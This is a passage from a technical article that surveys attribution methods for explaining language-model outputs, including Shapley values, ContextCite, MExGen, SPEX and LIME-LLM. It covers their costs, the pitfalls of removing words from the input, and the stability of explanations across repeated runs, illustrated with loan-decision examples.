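TokenSHAP always runs the prompts with exactly one token missing, then adds a random sample of other coalitions. A token's score is the average similarity for prompts that contain it minus the average for prompts that don't. The Shapley formula weights coalitions by size, but these averages don't, so the scores need not add up as efficiency requires. Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested the method by inserting random words into prompts. These ought to score lower than the real words. The gap in average score was 0.033 for TokenSHAP and 0.019 when they asked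 a language model to rate the words. Random scores should show no gap on average, but they gave one of 0.017, so much of TokenSHAP's result could be noise.

ContextCite relies on the assumption that only a few sentences matter for any one statement:

1. Toss a coin for each sentence of the document to decide whether to keep it.
2. Score the original reply, or one statement in it, with the shortened document.
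3. Repeat, for example 32 times.
4. Fit a linear model with *lasso*, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero.
5. Use the coefficients as the scores.

In one example, ContextCite uses 32 calls for a document of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression cannot determine 98 coefficients from 32 measurements. Lasso can if nearly all the true coefficients are zero, and *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) gives the same reason for using it on single tokens. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this assumption on summaries and answers to questions. They counted the sentences whose removal changed a statement's probability at least twofold, and usually found only a handful. The assumption is less safe for a reply that depends a little on every sentence, such as a judgement about the tone of a long complaint.

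In tests with two small models and three datasets, ContextCite with 32 calls matched or beat scores based on the model's attention weights, gradients and similarity of meaning. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in documents, ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first more than 95% of the time. A high score means that a sentence led the model to write a statement, whether or not the sentence supports it. If the model misreads a sentence and writes something false, ContextCite should point to the misread sentence, whereas a search for supporting evidence might find nothing.

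MExGen scores large pieces of text first, then splits only the highest-scoring ones and scores again. For a text with 20 sentences of 15 words each and a budget of 5 model calls per piece, scoring all 300 words would take 1,500 calls. Scoring the sentences takes 100, and scoring the words of the top two sentences together with the other 18 sentences takes 240 more, for a total of 340. But if two words in a sentence push the output in opposite directions, the sentence may score low as a whole, and MExGen then never scores its words individually.

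Within each stage, the engineer can remove one piece at a time or use a variant of LIME or SHAP that removes only a few pieces together. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested all three options on eight combinations of model and dataset by deleting the highest-ranked pieces and measuring how far the output score fell. They compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's own method for long inputs, and allowed PartitionSHAP at least as many calls to the model. All three MExGen variants did better in seven of the eight combinations. For Llama 3 answering questions about short passages, the best variant scored 57.0 and PartitionSHAP 38.5. In the remaining combination, the scores were close, at 32.1 against 33.2. Removing one piece at a time was at most about a tenth worse than the best variant, so the simplest method seems to provide much of the benefit.

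MExGen also outperformed the rankings that models gave when asked which parts of the document had mattered. With log probability as the output score, MExGen's best variant scored 19.0 on one set of news summaries and 17.4 on another, while the rankings from the 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.3 scored 9.5 and 7.1. Rankings from the much larger DeepSeek-V3 came closer on the second set, scoring 13.5 against MExGen's 14.1. The comparison somewhat favours MExGen, because MExGen calculated its rankings from the same output score that the test used.

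Other methods reduce computation by changing what they calculate. *AttriBoT* (2024) can use a smaller model in place of the one under study, which is faster, but the scores then partly reflect the smaller model's behaviour. *Amortised* estimators train a second network to predict Shapley values, so most of the computation happens once, during training. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent one, Seq2SHAP. It needs two runs of the model and one of the trained network per explanation, and it is 187 times faster than Kernel SHAP.

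Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues built Seq2SHAP for models that answer multiple-choice questions about images, where the answer is a single token. Its output score measures how far each piece pulls the answer towards what the model would say without the image. The trained network reads the model's internal activations, so customers of a closed commercial model could not use it.

### Is a language model just a classifier?

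In *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, Molnar defends Shapley values by arguing that a language model is just a classifier. The argument holds for a single next token if the log probabilities are available. A company that uses a language model to sort complaints into categories may be in this position, and its Shapley values then have the same faults as those for any other classifier.

For a longer reply, Molnar repeats the procedure for each token. The engineer scores "No", adds it to the input, and then scores the next token while keeping "No" fixed. Molnar considers this computationally demanding and somewhat tricky, but feasible. Formally, a whole reply is also a class, and a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows about $6 \times 10^{31}$ possible six-token replies. But each class is an exact wording, and the person affected usually wants to know about the decision or the advice.

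The reply is also only one of many that the model could have generated. In Molnar's example, "No" has a probability of about 36%, so nearly two thirds of replies sampled at a temperature of 1 would begin with some other token. Attribution can explain why the probability was 36% and not 10%, but "No" appeared this time by chance. Rauba and colleagues therefore sample many replies before and after changing a token and compare the two sets.

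Leaving the earlier tokens in place causes a further problem. In the invented loan letter, "refused" follows "We regret to inform you that your application has been". The model's own opening already implies a refusal, so "refused" is very probable whether or not the prompt mentions missed payments. The row of scores for "refused" would then show almost no influence from the missed payments. Their influence appears earlier, in the row for "regret". An auditor who looks up the row for the decisive word would conclude that the payment history hardly mattered.

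Generating a new reply for each coalition avoids this, because removing the missed payments can then change "regret" as well. An engineer who wants to explain a fixed reply needs another way to count indirect influence. CAGE, a method from Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, traces it through the text:

1. For each sentence of the reply, score every sentence before it, both in the prompt and in the reply so far.
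2. Set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest so that they add up to 1.
3. Treat the results as the weights of arrows that lead from earlier sentences to later ones.
4. Multiply the weights along each path from a prompt sentence to the answer, and add up the paths.

In a prompt, Ann has 3 boxes of 4 pens each and gives 2 pens away. The model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 − 2 = 10". Suppose the second line depends directly on the number of boxes with a weight of 0.05, on the pens per box with 0.05, on the gift with 0.40 and on the first line with 0.50. The first line depends equally on the number of boxes and the pens per box. Adding the indirect influence through the first line gives the number of boxes a score of 0.05 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.30. The pens per box also score 0.30, and the gift stays at 0.40. The direct scores alone would make the gift eight times as important as the number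 of boxes, even though solving the problem requires both.

With the weights in a matrix $A$, where $A_{ij}$ is the direct influence of sentence $j$ on sentence $i$, the total influence is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

Each power of $A$ adds paths that are one step longer, and $I$ is the identity matrix.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on school maths problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in. They measured *coverage*, the proportion of the relevant sentences that received roughly an equal share of the total score. Across five ways of calculating the direct scores and four small models, CAGE had better coverage than the direct scores alone in 17 of 20 comparisons. The average improvement was 40% and the largest 134%. Coverage assumes that a good explanation gives equal credit to everything a person would need to solve the problem, but the model may not have used the sentences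 equally. Tests that deleted high-scoring sentences don't depend on that assumption, and they showed smaller average gains of 16% on the maths problems and 11% on two other datasets.

The rescaling in step 2 makes a prompt sentence that lowered the answer's likelihood appear to have had no influence. It also makes a line that depended only weakly on the text before it pass on as much total influence as one that depended on it strongly. Walker and Ewetz report that results got substantially worse without these steps. They compared CAGE only with direct scores, not with ContextCite or MExGen, so it is unclear which of the three would be most useful to an auditor on a long reply. For a one-sentence reply, CAGE gives the same result as the direct scores.

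## Why can removing words give the wrong reason?

Every attribution method described so far compares a model's outputs with and without some piece of the input. In a table, the program can remove a value by replacing it with the column's average or with values from other people's rows. The resulting row may be odd, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years in the same job, but every cell still holds the right kind of value, and averaging the outputs over many such rows gives a usable estimate for someone whose value is unknown.

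Text has no average word to substitute, and a word sampled from another document rarely fits the gap. If the engineer leaves the word out, the remaining words form a different sentence.

### What each removal rule does to a sentence

Suppose a model is given the sentence "The applicant has not missed a payment" and assigns a 0.80 probability that the lender should approve the loan. To score the word "not", an engineer tries four removal rules. The numbers are invented.

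| Removal rule | What the model reads | Probability | Score for "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The applicant has missed a payment. | 0.30 | +0.50 |
| Masking | The applicant has ____ missed a payment. | 0.55 | +0.25 |
| Substitution with a similar word | The applicant has never missed a payment. | 0.82 | −0.02 |
| Rewriting by another model | The applicant has recently missed a payment. | 0.20 | +0.60 |

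Each score is correct for its comparison, so the word "not" can look decisive or irrelevant depending on a setting that the chart's reader may not see.

Masking replaces a word with a placeholder. This suits BERT, an older language model trained to guess masked words, better than it suits models that write text. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) avoids masking for such models because it produces degenerate outputs, and instead compares deleting words with replacing them with words sampled from other texts. In its example, a classifier gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive. Deleting everything except "gorgeous" and "seductive" lowers the probability to 0.72. Replacing the other words instead produces "gorgeous a seductive an", with a probability of 0.61. An empty text gets 0.50, so the same two words preserve 79% of the signal under deletion and 39%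 under replacement. Tests of faithfulness that remove words have the same weakness, because their results also depend on how the words are removed.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five ways of removing tokens from the input to classifiers built from BERT and a related model. They removed the same random tokens each time, so any difference in accuracy came from the removal method. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy was up to 10 points lower with zeros in place of the removed tokens than with the mask placeholder. Averaging over plausible words for each gap often gave accuracy more than 10 points below the best method, so natural-looking replacements are not automatically safer.

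Rauba and colleagues replace words with others that are close in meaning or use. In one of their examples, a model's answer to a request for legal advice is sensitive to the person's name. Swapping one name for another leaves the sentence intact and shows whether the name affects the answer, which an auditor might well want to know. For other words, the closest substitute may be a synonym, in which case an essential word scores close to zero, as "not" does in the table.

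### Reactions to broken text

A sentence with words removed is unlike the text a model was trained on, and the model can be confident about it for no good reason. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the least important word from an input for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. They cut one question about a passage on Nikola Tesla from "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did". The model still answered correctly, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. When 200 questions were shortened this way, people's score for overlap with the correct answer fell from about 81 to 32 out of 100.

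Feng and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the model. In another example, the passage listed where two American football teams had practised, and the question was about the Broncos. The model's gradients ranked "Broncos" as the least important word, and deleting it barely changed the model's confidence, even though nobody could then tell which team the question was about. The low score accurately describes a model that doesn't use the team's name. But some failures appear only after several words are removed, so deleting each word separately won't reveal them.

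Hase and colleagues explain why removing a word can distort its score even when the model works well on ordinary text. Suppose a classifier learns the sentiment of single words, and an engineer explains its prediction for "superb" by replacing the word with a placeholder. The placeholder wasn't in the training data, so the classifier's output for it depends largely on the random starting weights. If "superb" gets 0.95 and the placeholder happens to get 0.50, the word's score is the difference, 0.45. If another training run raises the placeholder's output to 0.90, the word's score drops to 0.05.

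Hase and colleagues accept that the score correctly measures how much the replacement changed the output. But they object that people expect the score to show what the model learned from its data, and part of it comes from the random seed. They propose training the classifier on texts with words removed as well, which a customer of a commercial language model can't do.

The problem grows with the amount of text removed. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found in *Double Trouble* that three BERT classifiers lost only 1 to 5 points of accuracy when one word was deleted, but 16 to 26 points on LIME's altered copies, which lack about half the words on average. Some of that loss is unavoidable because the missing words carried information, but LIME still fits its linear model to many texts on which the classifier performs badly.

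### Changed meaning

Deleting "not" makes a sentence state the opposite, rather than just withholding information. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" switches a classifier's prediction from positive to negative. The score for "never" therefore compares praise with criticism, but a reader may assume the comparison is with a review that doesn't mention the acting. Methods that score words separately also give "fails" a positive score here, which is hard to interpret without knowing that the score depends on "never".

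Removing whole sentences keeps the grammar intact but can change the meaning. A loan file might contain the sentences "The applicant missed two payments in March. The bank later found that its own system had caused this." Deleting the second sentence makes the missed payments look like the applicant's fault, and deleting the first leaves "this" referring to nothing. Scoring the two sentences as one piece avoids both problems.

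### Answers from memory

A language model may have already learned the answer in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses a definition of attribution that gives a score to each unit of the supplied context, but none to what the model learned in training. With Shapley values, this knowledge is included in $v(\varnothing)$, the output score when every piece of context is absent. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant is given a guideline and asked for the usual dose of a common painkiller. If its probability of giving the right dose is 0.97 with the guideline and 0.95 without it, efficiency requires the scores of the guideline's sentences to add up to 0.02.

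The model may have used the guideline even though its answer stayed the same without it. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) used a probe, a small classifier trained to tell whether an answer came from memory or from the context. When a known fact appeared with an unrelated passage, the probe attributed 92% of answers to memory. When either memory or the passage alone could supply the answer, it attributed 87% to the passage. If the probe is right, a model can take its answer from a document and still give the same answer from memory once the document is removed, so an unchanged answer shows only that the model didn't need the document.

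Low scores are sometimes accurate. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites work in which models kept predicting a sentiment after researchers removed every word that expressed sentiment, so those predictions did not depend on the removed words.

Engineers can easily check for this by running the model with all the scored pieces removed and reporting the result beside the attribution. If the output score barely changes, the attribution is dividing a very small change among the pieces, so small differences between sentences mean little.

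### Refusals and requests for clarification

A classifier outputs one of its labels even when the input is broken, but a language model can respond with a clarifying question. If an engineer deletes "a loan" from a prompt that asks whether an applicant should get a loan, the model may reply "What is the applicant applying for?" This reply shares few words with the original one, so a tool that compares wording, such as TokenSHAP, gives "a loan" a high score. The phrase gets that score because it made the question intelligible, even though it did not favour either decision.

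Altered prompts can also make a model refuse to answer, and *From Plausible to Actionable* warns that this is more likely when the text looks unnatural. If the engineer sorts replies only into "approved" and "refused", a program that searches for refusals could count "I can't help with that" as a rejected loan. Adding a third category for replies that contain no decision avoids this error and lets the engineer report how many altered prompts produced such replies.

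### Either sentence or both

Attributions can mislead even if every altered prompt is fluent and the model answers each one sensibly. Suppose a loan file contains sentence A, "The applicant missed two payments", and sentence B, "The applicant has an unpaid court judgment". Let $v = 1$ if a model rejects the application and $v = 0$ if it approves. One model rejects the applicant if either sentence is present, while another rejects only if both are present.

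| Sentences present | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The first model behaves like the golf predictor in Captum's tutorial. Each sentence has a Shapley value of 0.5, but removing either one alone from the full file gives it a score of 0. In the second model, the sentence added first contributes nothing and the one added second contributes 1. Each sentence comes second in half of the orders, so the Shapley values are again 0.5 each, but removing either sentence alone gives it a score of 1.

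If an applicant shows that the missed payments were an error, the first model would still reject the loan, but the second would approve it. The Shapley values don't show this difference. Removing one sentence at a time gives the right practical answer here, but a reader could conclude from the two zeros it produces for the first model that the model used neither sentence.

An *interaction score* measures how far the joint effect of two pieces differs from the sum of their separate effects. With only two pieces, the formula in *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), a paper on robot control, reduces to

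$$I_{AB} = v(A,B) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\varnothing)$$

The score is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the first model and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for the second. A positive score suggests that the pieces complement each other, while a negative score suggests that they duplicate each other or that one suppresses the other's effect.

*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that deployed prompts often contain repeated instructions and overlapping search results. If five retrieved passages each contain the fact that determines the answer, and any one of them is enough, each gets a Shapley value of 0.2, and removing any single passage has no effect. A reader could easily overlook that fact.

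Removing one piece at a time can also mislead when there are no exact duplicates. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a case with three cooperating language-model agents. The game-theoretic calculation gave them credits of 3, 11 and 0, while removing one agent at a time gave 0, 8 and 0.

### What interaction scores add and cost

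SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, finds interactions among many pieces. It writes the output score as a sum with one coefficient $F(T)$ for each subset $T$ of the pieces:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T)$$

For the two loan models, the coefficients are:

| | $F(\varnothing)$ | $F(A)$ | $F(B)$ | $F(A,B)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Both are needed | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 |

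Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, list the formulas that turn these coefficients into other scores. The Shapley value is

$$\phi_i = -2 \sum_{T \ni i,\ |T|\ \text{odd}} \frac{F(T)}{|T|}$$

The sum includes only subsets with an odd number of pieces, so it excludes the coefficient for the pair. For sentence A, the sum is −2 × (−0.25) = 0.5 in both models. Multiplying the pair's coefficient by 4 gives the interaction scores of −1 and +1.

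A hundred sentences form 4,950 pairs and about 75 million groups of five, so a program can't test every group. Earlier methods handled about 20 pieces. SPEX handles about 1,000 by assuming that only a few groups matter. It chooses which pieces to mask using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering a message from a noisy signal. This lets it identify the important groups from the pattern of outputs.

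Kang and colleagues tried SPEX on a changed version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track. GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92% of the time. SHAP attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever", which Kang and colleagues take as a sign that the model was responding to the familiar puzzle. The interaction is a more useful clue than two separate word scores, although it doesn't prove their interpretation.

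In tests on film reviews and two question-answering datasets, SPEX predicted the effect of masking up to about 20% better than methods that score each piece separately. It also found sentences that people had marked as necessary for an answer. In one text of 128 sentences, its top group of three was exactly the three marked sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotators marked which sentences were necessary but not how those sentences combine. The match is therefore stronger evidence that SPEX chose the right sentences than that it correctly identified an interaction between them.

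Most of the computing time goes to calling the model. For 100 pieces of input and interactions among up to five of them, SPEX needs about 20,000 calls, which would take five and a half hours at one second each. ProxySPEX needs roughly a tenth as many. It runs the model on randomly masked inputs, trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs, and reads the interactions from the trees. This works when large interactions among several pieces come with large interactions among fewer of them. Butler and colleagues found this pattern in 20 examples from each of two tasks, but in their simulations ProxySPEX did worse without it.

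On four datasets, ProxySPEX fitted the models' behaviour about 15% to 25% better than lasso, the regression that ContextCite uses. But matching the full set of interactions took around 200 coefficients, which is too many to explain a decision to a loan applicant. Both methods also rely on masking. They can tell whether either of two words is enough or both are needed, but if the model reacts strangely to placeholders, they will describe that reaction in more detail.

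### Do fluent replacements help?

If broken text is the problem, one remedy is to fill the gaps with natural words. Pham and colleagues tested an early version of this, called *input marginalisation*. It uses BERT to generate candidate words for the gap, then averages the classifier's outputs over them, weighted by the probability BERT assigns to each word.

The method fails when the missing word is easy to guess. In a sentence about people preparing "hot air balloons", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so the method compares the original sentence almost entirely with itself. If the score is measured in probabilities, it can't exceed 0.0003 for "hot", however much the classifier relies on the word. When Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's final layer, the score stayed near zero. Across three datasets, BERT guessed the exact missing word 49% to 65% of the time.

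Pham and colleagues found no evidence that input marginalisation was better than deleting one word. Filling the gaps in LIME's altered copies helped a little. When they removed the highest-scoring words and trained new classifiers on the remaining text, accuracy fell slightly further if the filled version had scored the words, which suggests that it had found more informative ones. However, the filled version matched the words people had highlighted no better than the original did.

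Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, use a much stronger model to fill the gaps:

1. Choose which words of the text to keep and which to replace.
2. Have Claude Sonnet 4.5 fill the gaps without changing the other words.
3. In ten copies, instruct it to preserve the original label, and in ten others to push the text towards a different label.
4. Run the classifier on the 20 copies and fit a linear model, as in LIME.

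They tested it on 150 short texts that BERT classifiers had labelled correctly, 50 each for sentiment, toxic language and grammar. They measured how well the scores ranked human-highlighted words above the rest. The result is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one.

| Method | Sentiment | Toxic language | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| PartitionSHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
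| LLiMe (free paraphrase) | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Mihaila and colleagues report improvements of 34% to 135% over LIME. The largest is on grammar, where LIME did much worse than random. The gain over PartitionSHAP on that task is only about 0.05. The test also measures how plausible an explanation seems to people, but a classifier may rely on words that no person would highlight.

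The third step can also make the linear model credit a removed word with the effect of its replacement. If "film" is removed from the review "The film was beautiful", a model told to make the review negative might write "The failure was beautiful". If the probability of a positive label then falls from 0.95 to 0.40, the linear model counts the fall towards the importance of "film", although "failure" caused it. LIME-LLM is also more likely to replace words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, and its instructions forbid synonyms for them in the copies meant to change the label. Part of the agreement with human readers may therefore come from how Claude selects important words.

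Free paraphrase makes it even harder to isolate a word's effect, because grammar, tone and vocabulary can all change at once. Mihaila and colleagues make this criticism of LLiMe, an earlier method that paraphrases whole texts. LLiMe also failed to explain 86% of the toxic texts, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases. *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that language models may favour text they generated, so a generated replacement can change the output through its style alone.

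LIME-LLM makes one call to Claude per explanation and took about 23 seconds per text, which is practical for a sample of decisions. Mihaila and colleagues have not tested it on long documents or on models that write text.

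## How stable are the explanations?

Even with a sensible removal rule, a tool can rank different words at the top if someone runs it twice on the same prompt, because it may randomly sample different coalitions or the model may reply differently to the same coalition. Explanations can also change when someone rewords the prompt or splits it differently, or when the provider replaces the model.

| What changes | Common measure | Do more model calls help? |
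|---|---|---|
| The coalitions the tool tries | Rank correlation between runs | Yes, and trying every coalition solves the problem |
| The model's replies | Variance of each score across runs | Yes, but small scores need very many calls |
| The wording or splitting of the prompt | Overlap of the top few pieces | Not if the engineer keeps to one version of the prompt |
| The model | Correlation between the models' explanations | No |

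The usual rank correlation is Spearman's, which is 1 when two runs put the pieces in the same order, about 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

### Random choice of coalitions

*Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) explained the predictions of two BERT classifiers, using 500 texts and five random seeds for each. One classifier labelled Yelp reviews as positive or negative, and the other judged whether one sentence follows from another, using the MNLI dataset. A classifier always gives the same output for the same input, so any change in the scores between seeds came from the choice of coalitions.

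| Method | Rank correlation, Yelp | Top-five tokens shared, Yelp | Rank correlation, MNLI | Seconds per Yelp text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, 25 coalitions | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.06 | 2 |
| Kernel SHAP, 200 | 0.16 | 1.1 | 0.24 | 3 |
| Kernel SHAP, 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.5 | 0.52 | 33 |
| Kernel SHAP, 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.7 | 0.76 | 123 |
| 25 random joining orders | 0.84 | 3.4 | 0.75 | 184 |

With 200 coalitions, a common setting, two explanations of the same review shared about one of their top five tokens. The last method, which adds the tokens one at a time in 25 random orders, is much more stable but needs about 2,500 calls for a text of 100 tokens. With a language model that takes one second per call, 8,000 coalitions would take more than two hours.

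The scores can look stable even when the ranking isn't. With 25 coalitions, the mean squared difference between the scores from two runs on Yelp rounded to 0.00, although the rankings were almost unrelated. In a long text, most scores are close to zero, so tiny changes can reorder them.

Stability fell as the texts got longer, and it was already noticeably lower at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues explain that a single word or short phrase can decide the label, so the tool has to test each one often enough. A longer text contains more words and phrases, so a fixed number of coalitions covers each one less well. Yang's doctoral dissertation, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), includes the same experiment, so it isn't an independent replication.

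Using fewer, larger pieces avoids this source of instability. A prompt of six paragraphs has only 64 coalitions, so the tool can try them all.

### Random replies

When a model samples its replies, the Shapley scores may no longer add up. Naudot and colleagues proved in their paper on llmSHAP that efficiency can fail if the tool asks for a new reply each time a coalition comes up in the calculation. Suppose a prompt has two pieces, $a$ and $b$, and the model produces these output scores:

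| Pieces present | First draw | Second draw |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| $a$ | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| $b$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The tool scores $a$ with the first draws and $b$ with the second:

$$\phi_a = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.6 - 0.2) + (1.0 - 0.5)\big] = 0.45$$

$$\phi_b = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.5 - 0.2) + (1.0 - 0.4)\big] = 0.45$$

The scores add up to 0.90, but efficiency requires 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.80. The calculation uses the output score for $a$ alone twice, adding it when $a$ joins the empty prompt and subtracting it when $b$ joins $a$. The two values would cancel if they were equal, but here they are 0.6 and 0.4, so half the difference remains in the total.

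If the tool stores the reply to each coalition and reuses it, the scores add up correctly again. When it stores the first draw, $a$ still scores 0.45 but $b$ scores 0.35, for a total of 0.80. Reusing replies also reduces the number of calls for ten pieces from 10,240 to 1,024.

However, Naudot and colleagues warn that storing replies can make the model look less random than it is in use. In this example, the stored reply also determines which piece scores higher. If the tool had stored 0.4 for $a$ alone, $a$ would have scored 0.35 and $b$ 0.45. The scores add up to 0.80 in both cases, and if the two draws are equally likely, the scores based on the average replies are 0.40 each. A user who sees only one result would have no reason to suspect a tie.

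Randomness also weakens the null player property, under which a piece of the input that adds nothing scores zero. The llmSHAP proof of this property applies only if the measured output is the same with and without the piece, whichever other pieces are included. Sampled replies vary between runs, so a useless piece will usually get a small positive or negative score by chance.

An engineer can reduce the noise by drawing several replies per coalition and averaging them. Efficiency holds only if the tool stores these averages instead of drawing a new set of replies each time. Storing them hides the randomness from users, but the tool can show it by reporting how much the individual replies varied.

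How many draws this takes depends on the size of the score. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise in one output score. Each measured contribution is the difference between two noisy scores, so its noise has variance $2\sigma^2$, and the average of $K$ independent contributions has a standard error of at least $\sqrt{2\sigma^2/K}$. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) derives from this that the number of samples must grow in proportion to

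$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\phi^2}$$

where $\phi$ is the piece's true score. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.1 and the engineer wants a standard error no larger than a quarter of the score. Noise alone then requires 8 samples for a score of 0.2, but 800 for a score of 0.02.

Experiments show similar gains from repetition. In *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026), which studies uncertain inputs in general, the variance of the estimated scores fell roughly in proportion to the number of repeated calculations. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) scores the documents behind a summary by having a language model write summaries and grade them. Repeating the grading made the scores more stable, but more than four repetitions helped little. However, regrading the same summary can't remove the randomness in how the model wrote it, and writing more summaries takes more computation.

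Sampling settings matter too. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) introduces a method that uses second derivatives, so it needs access to the model's internals. The method's results on three tests of attribution quality changed by less than 1% across several temperatures and other sampling settings. The paper reports that methods based on removing pieces vary markedly with these settings. But similar test results at every temperature don't guarantee similar rankings.

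### Variation at temperature 0

At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt should always give the same reply. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

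Rounding can make a model give different outputs for the same prompt. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, but subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding difference can decide which one the software picks. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the same effect.

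If one token differs, the rest of the reply can diverge. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that changing the number or type of graphics processors could change a model's replies, especially in models that write a long reasoning trace.

Scoring a fixed reply avoids this divergence because the tokens stay the same, but their probabilities can still vary. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this variation on several models and processors and found it negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Attributions for tokens in that middle range are therefore more affected by it.

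A deployer that runs its own model can fix the order of the additions. With Thinking Machines' modified software, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of that software took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software. Customers of a commercial provider can't make this change, and some can't set the temperature to 0. They can still send the unaltered prompt several times and see how much the output score varies. If it varies by 0.05, a piece of the prompt that scores 0.03 in a single run may have had no effect.

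Temperature 0 may also be the wrong setting to use for explanations. If a lender's assistant writes to customers at temperature 1, an explanation computed at temperature 0 describes a reply that many of them wouldn't get.

### Repeated runs on generated text

In *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025), Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues adapted LIME to generated text, using the shift in the reply's meaning as the output score. They ran their tool ten times on the prompt "What is the meaning of life?", with 64 altered prompts per run, and calculated how much the tokens' scores varied. The standard deviation was 0.005 for GPT-3.5, 0.033 for Claude 2.1 and 0.066 for Llama 3.1 70B.

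Dehghani and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 gave the most reliable attributions, at least for this prompt. One six-word question is a weak basis for comparing models, and all three models are now old. The standard deviation also doesn't show whether the ranking changed. A variation of 0.066 could easily reverse two scores 0.05 apart, but would matter little if the gap were 0.5.

The best evidence of stability on a more recent model comes from finance. In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) had ChatGPT-5.2 rate the risk described in companies' annual reports on a scale from 0 to 10. They treated everything under one risk heading as a single piece, which gave six or seven pieces per report, few enough to calculate the Shapley values from all coalitions. They repeated the calculation 30 times for each of three companies. For each heading, they measured the average number of places between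 its rank in a single run and its rank in the overall results.

These are the results for Silicon Valley Bank's 2022 report:

| Risk heading | Average score | Average change in rank |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | 4.04 | 0.00 |
| Market and liquidity | 2.75 | 0.00 |
| Operational | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Legal, compliance and regulatory | 1.01 | 0.67 |
| Strategic, reputational and other | 0.96 | 1.03 |
| General | 0.22 | 0.00 |

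Credit came first and market risk second in all 30 runs. The confidence interval for credit was 3.92 to 4.15, so a single run typically differed from the average by about 0.3, far less than the 1.29 gap between the top two headings. The results were similar for the reports of Wells Fargo and the shoe company Crocs. Headings with clearly different scores kept their ranks, while those with close scores moved by less than one place on average.

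The three middle headings for Silicon Valley Bank were in practically random order. Shuffling them before each run would give expected changes in rank of 1, 0.67 and 1, almost exactly what Chen and Guo measured. They consider this acceptable because a strict order isn't crucial when scores are so close. That is reasonable for a chart that shows all six scores with their uncertainty, but it would be a problem for a letter that had to state the top three reasons, because chance would decide the third. The scores vary so much between runs that telling 1.02 from 1.01 would take several thousand runs.

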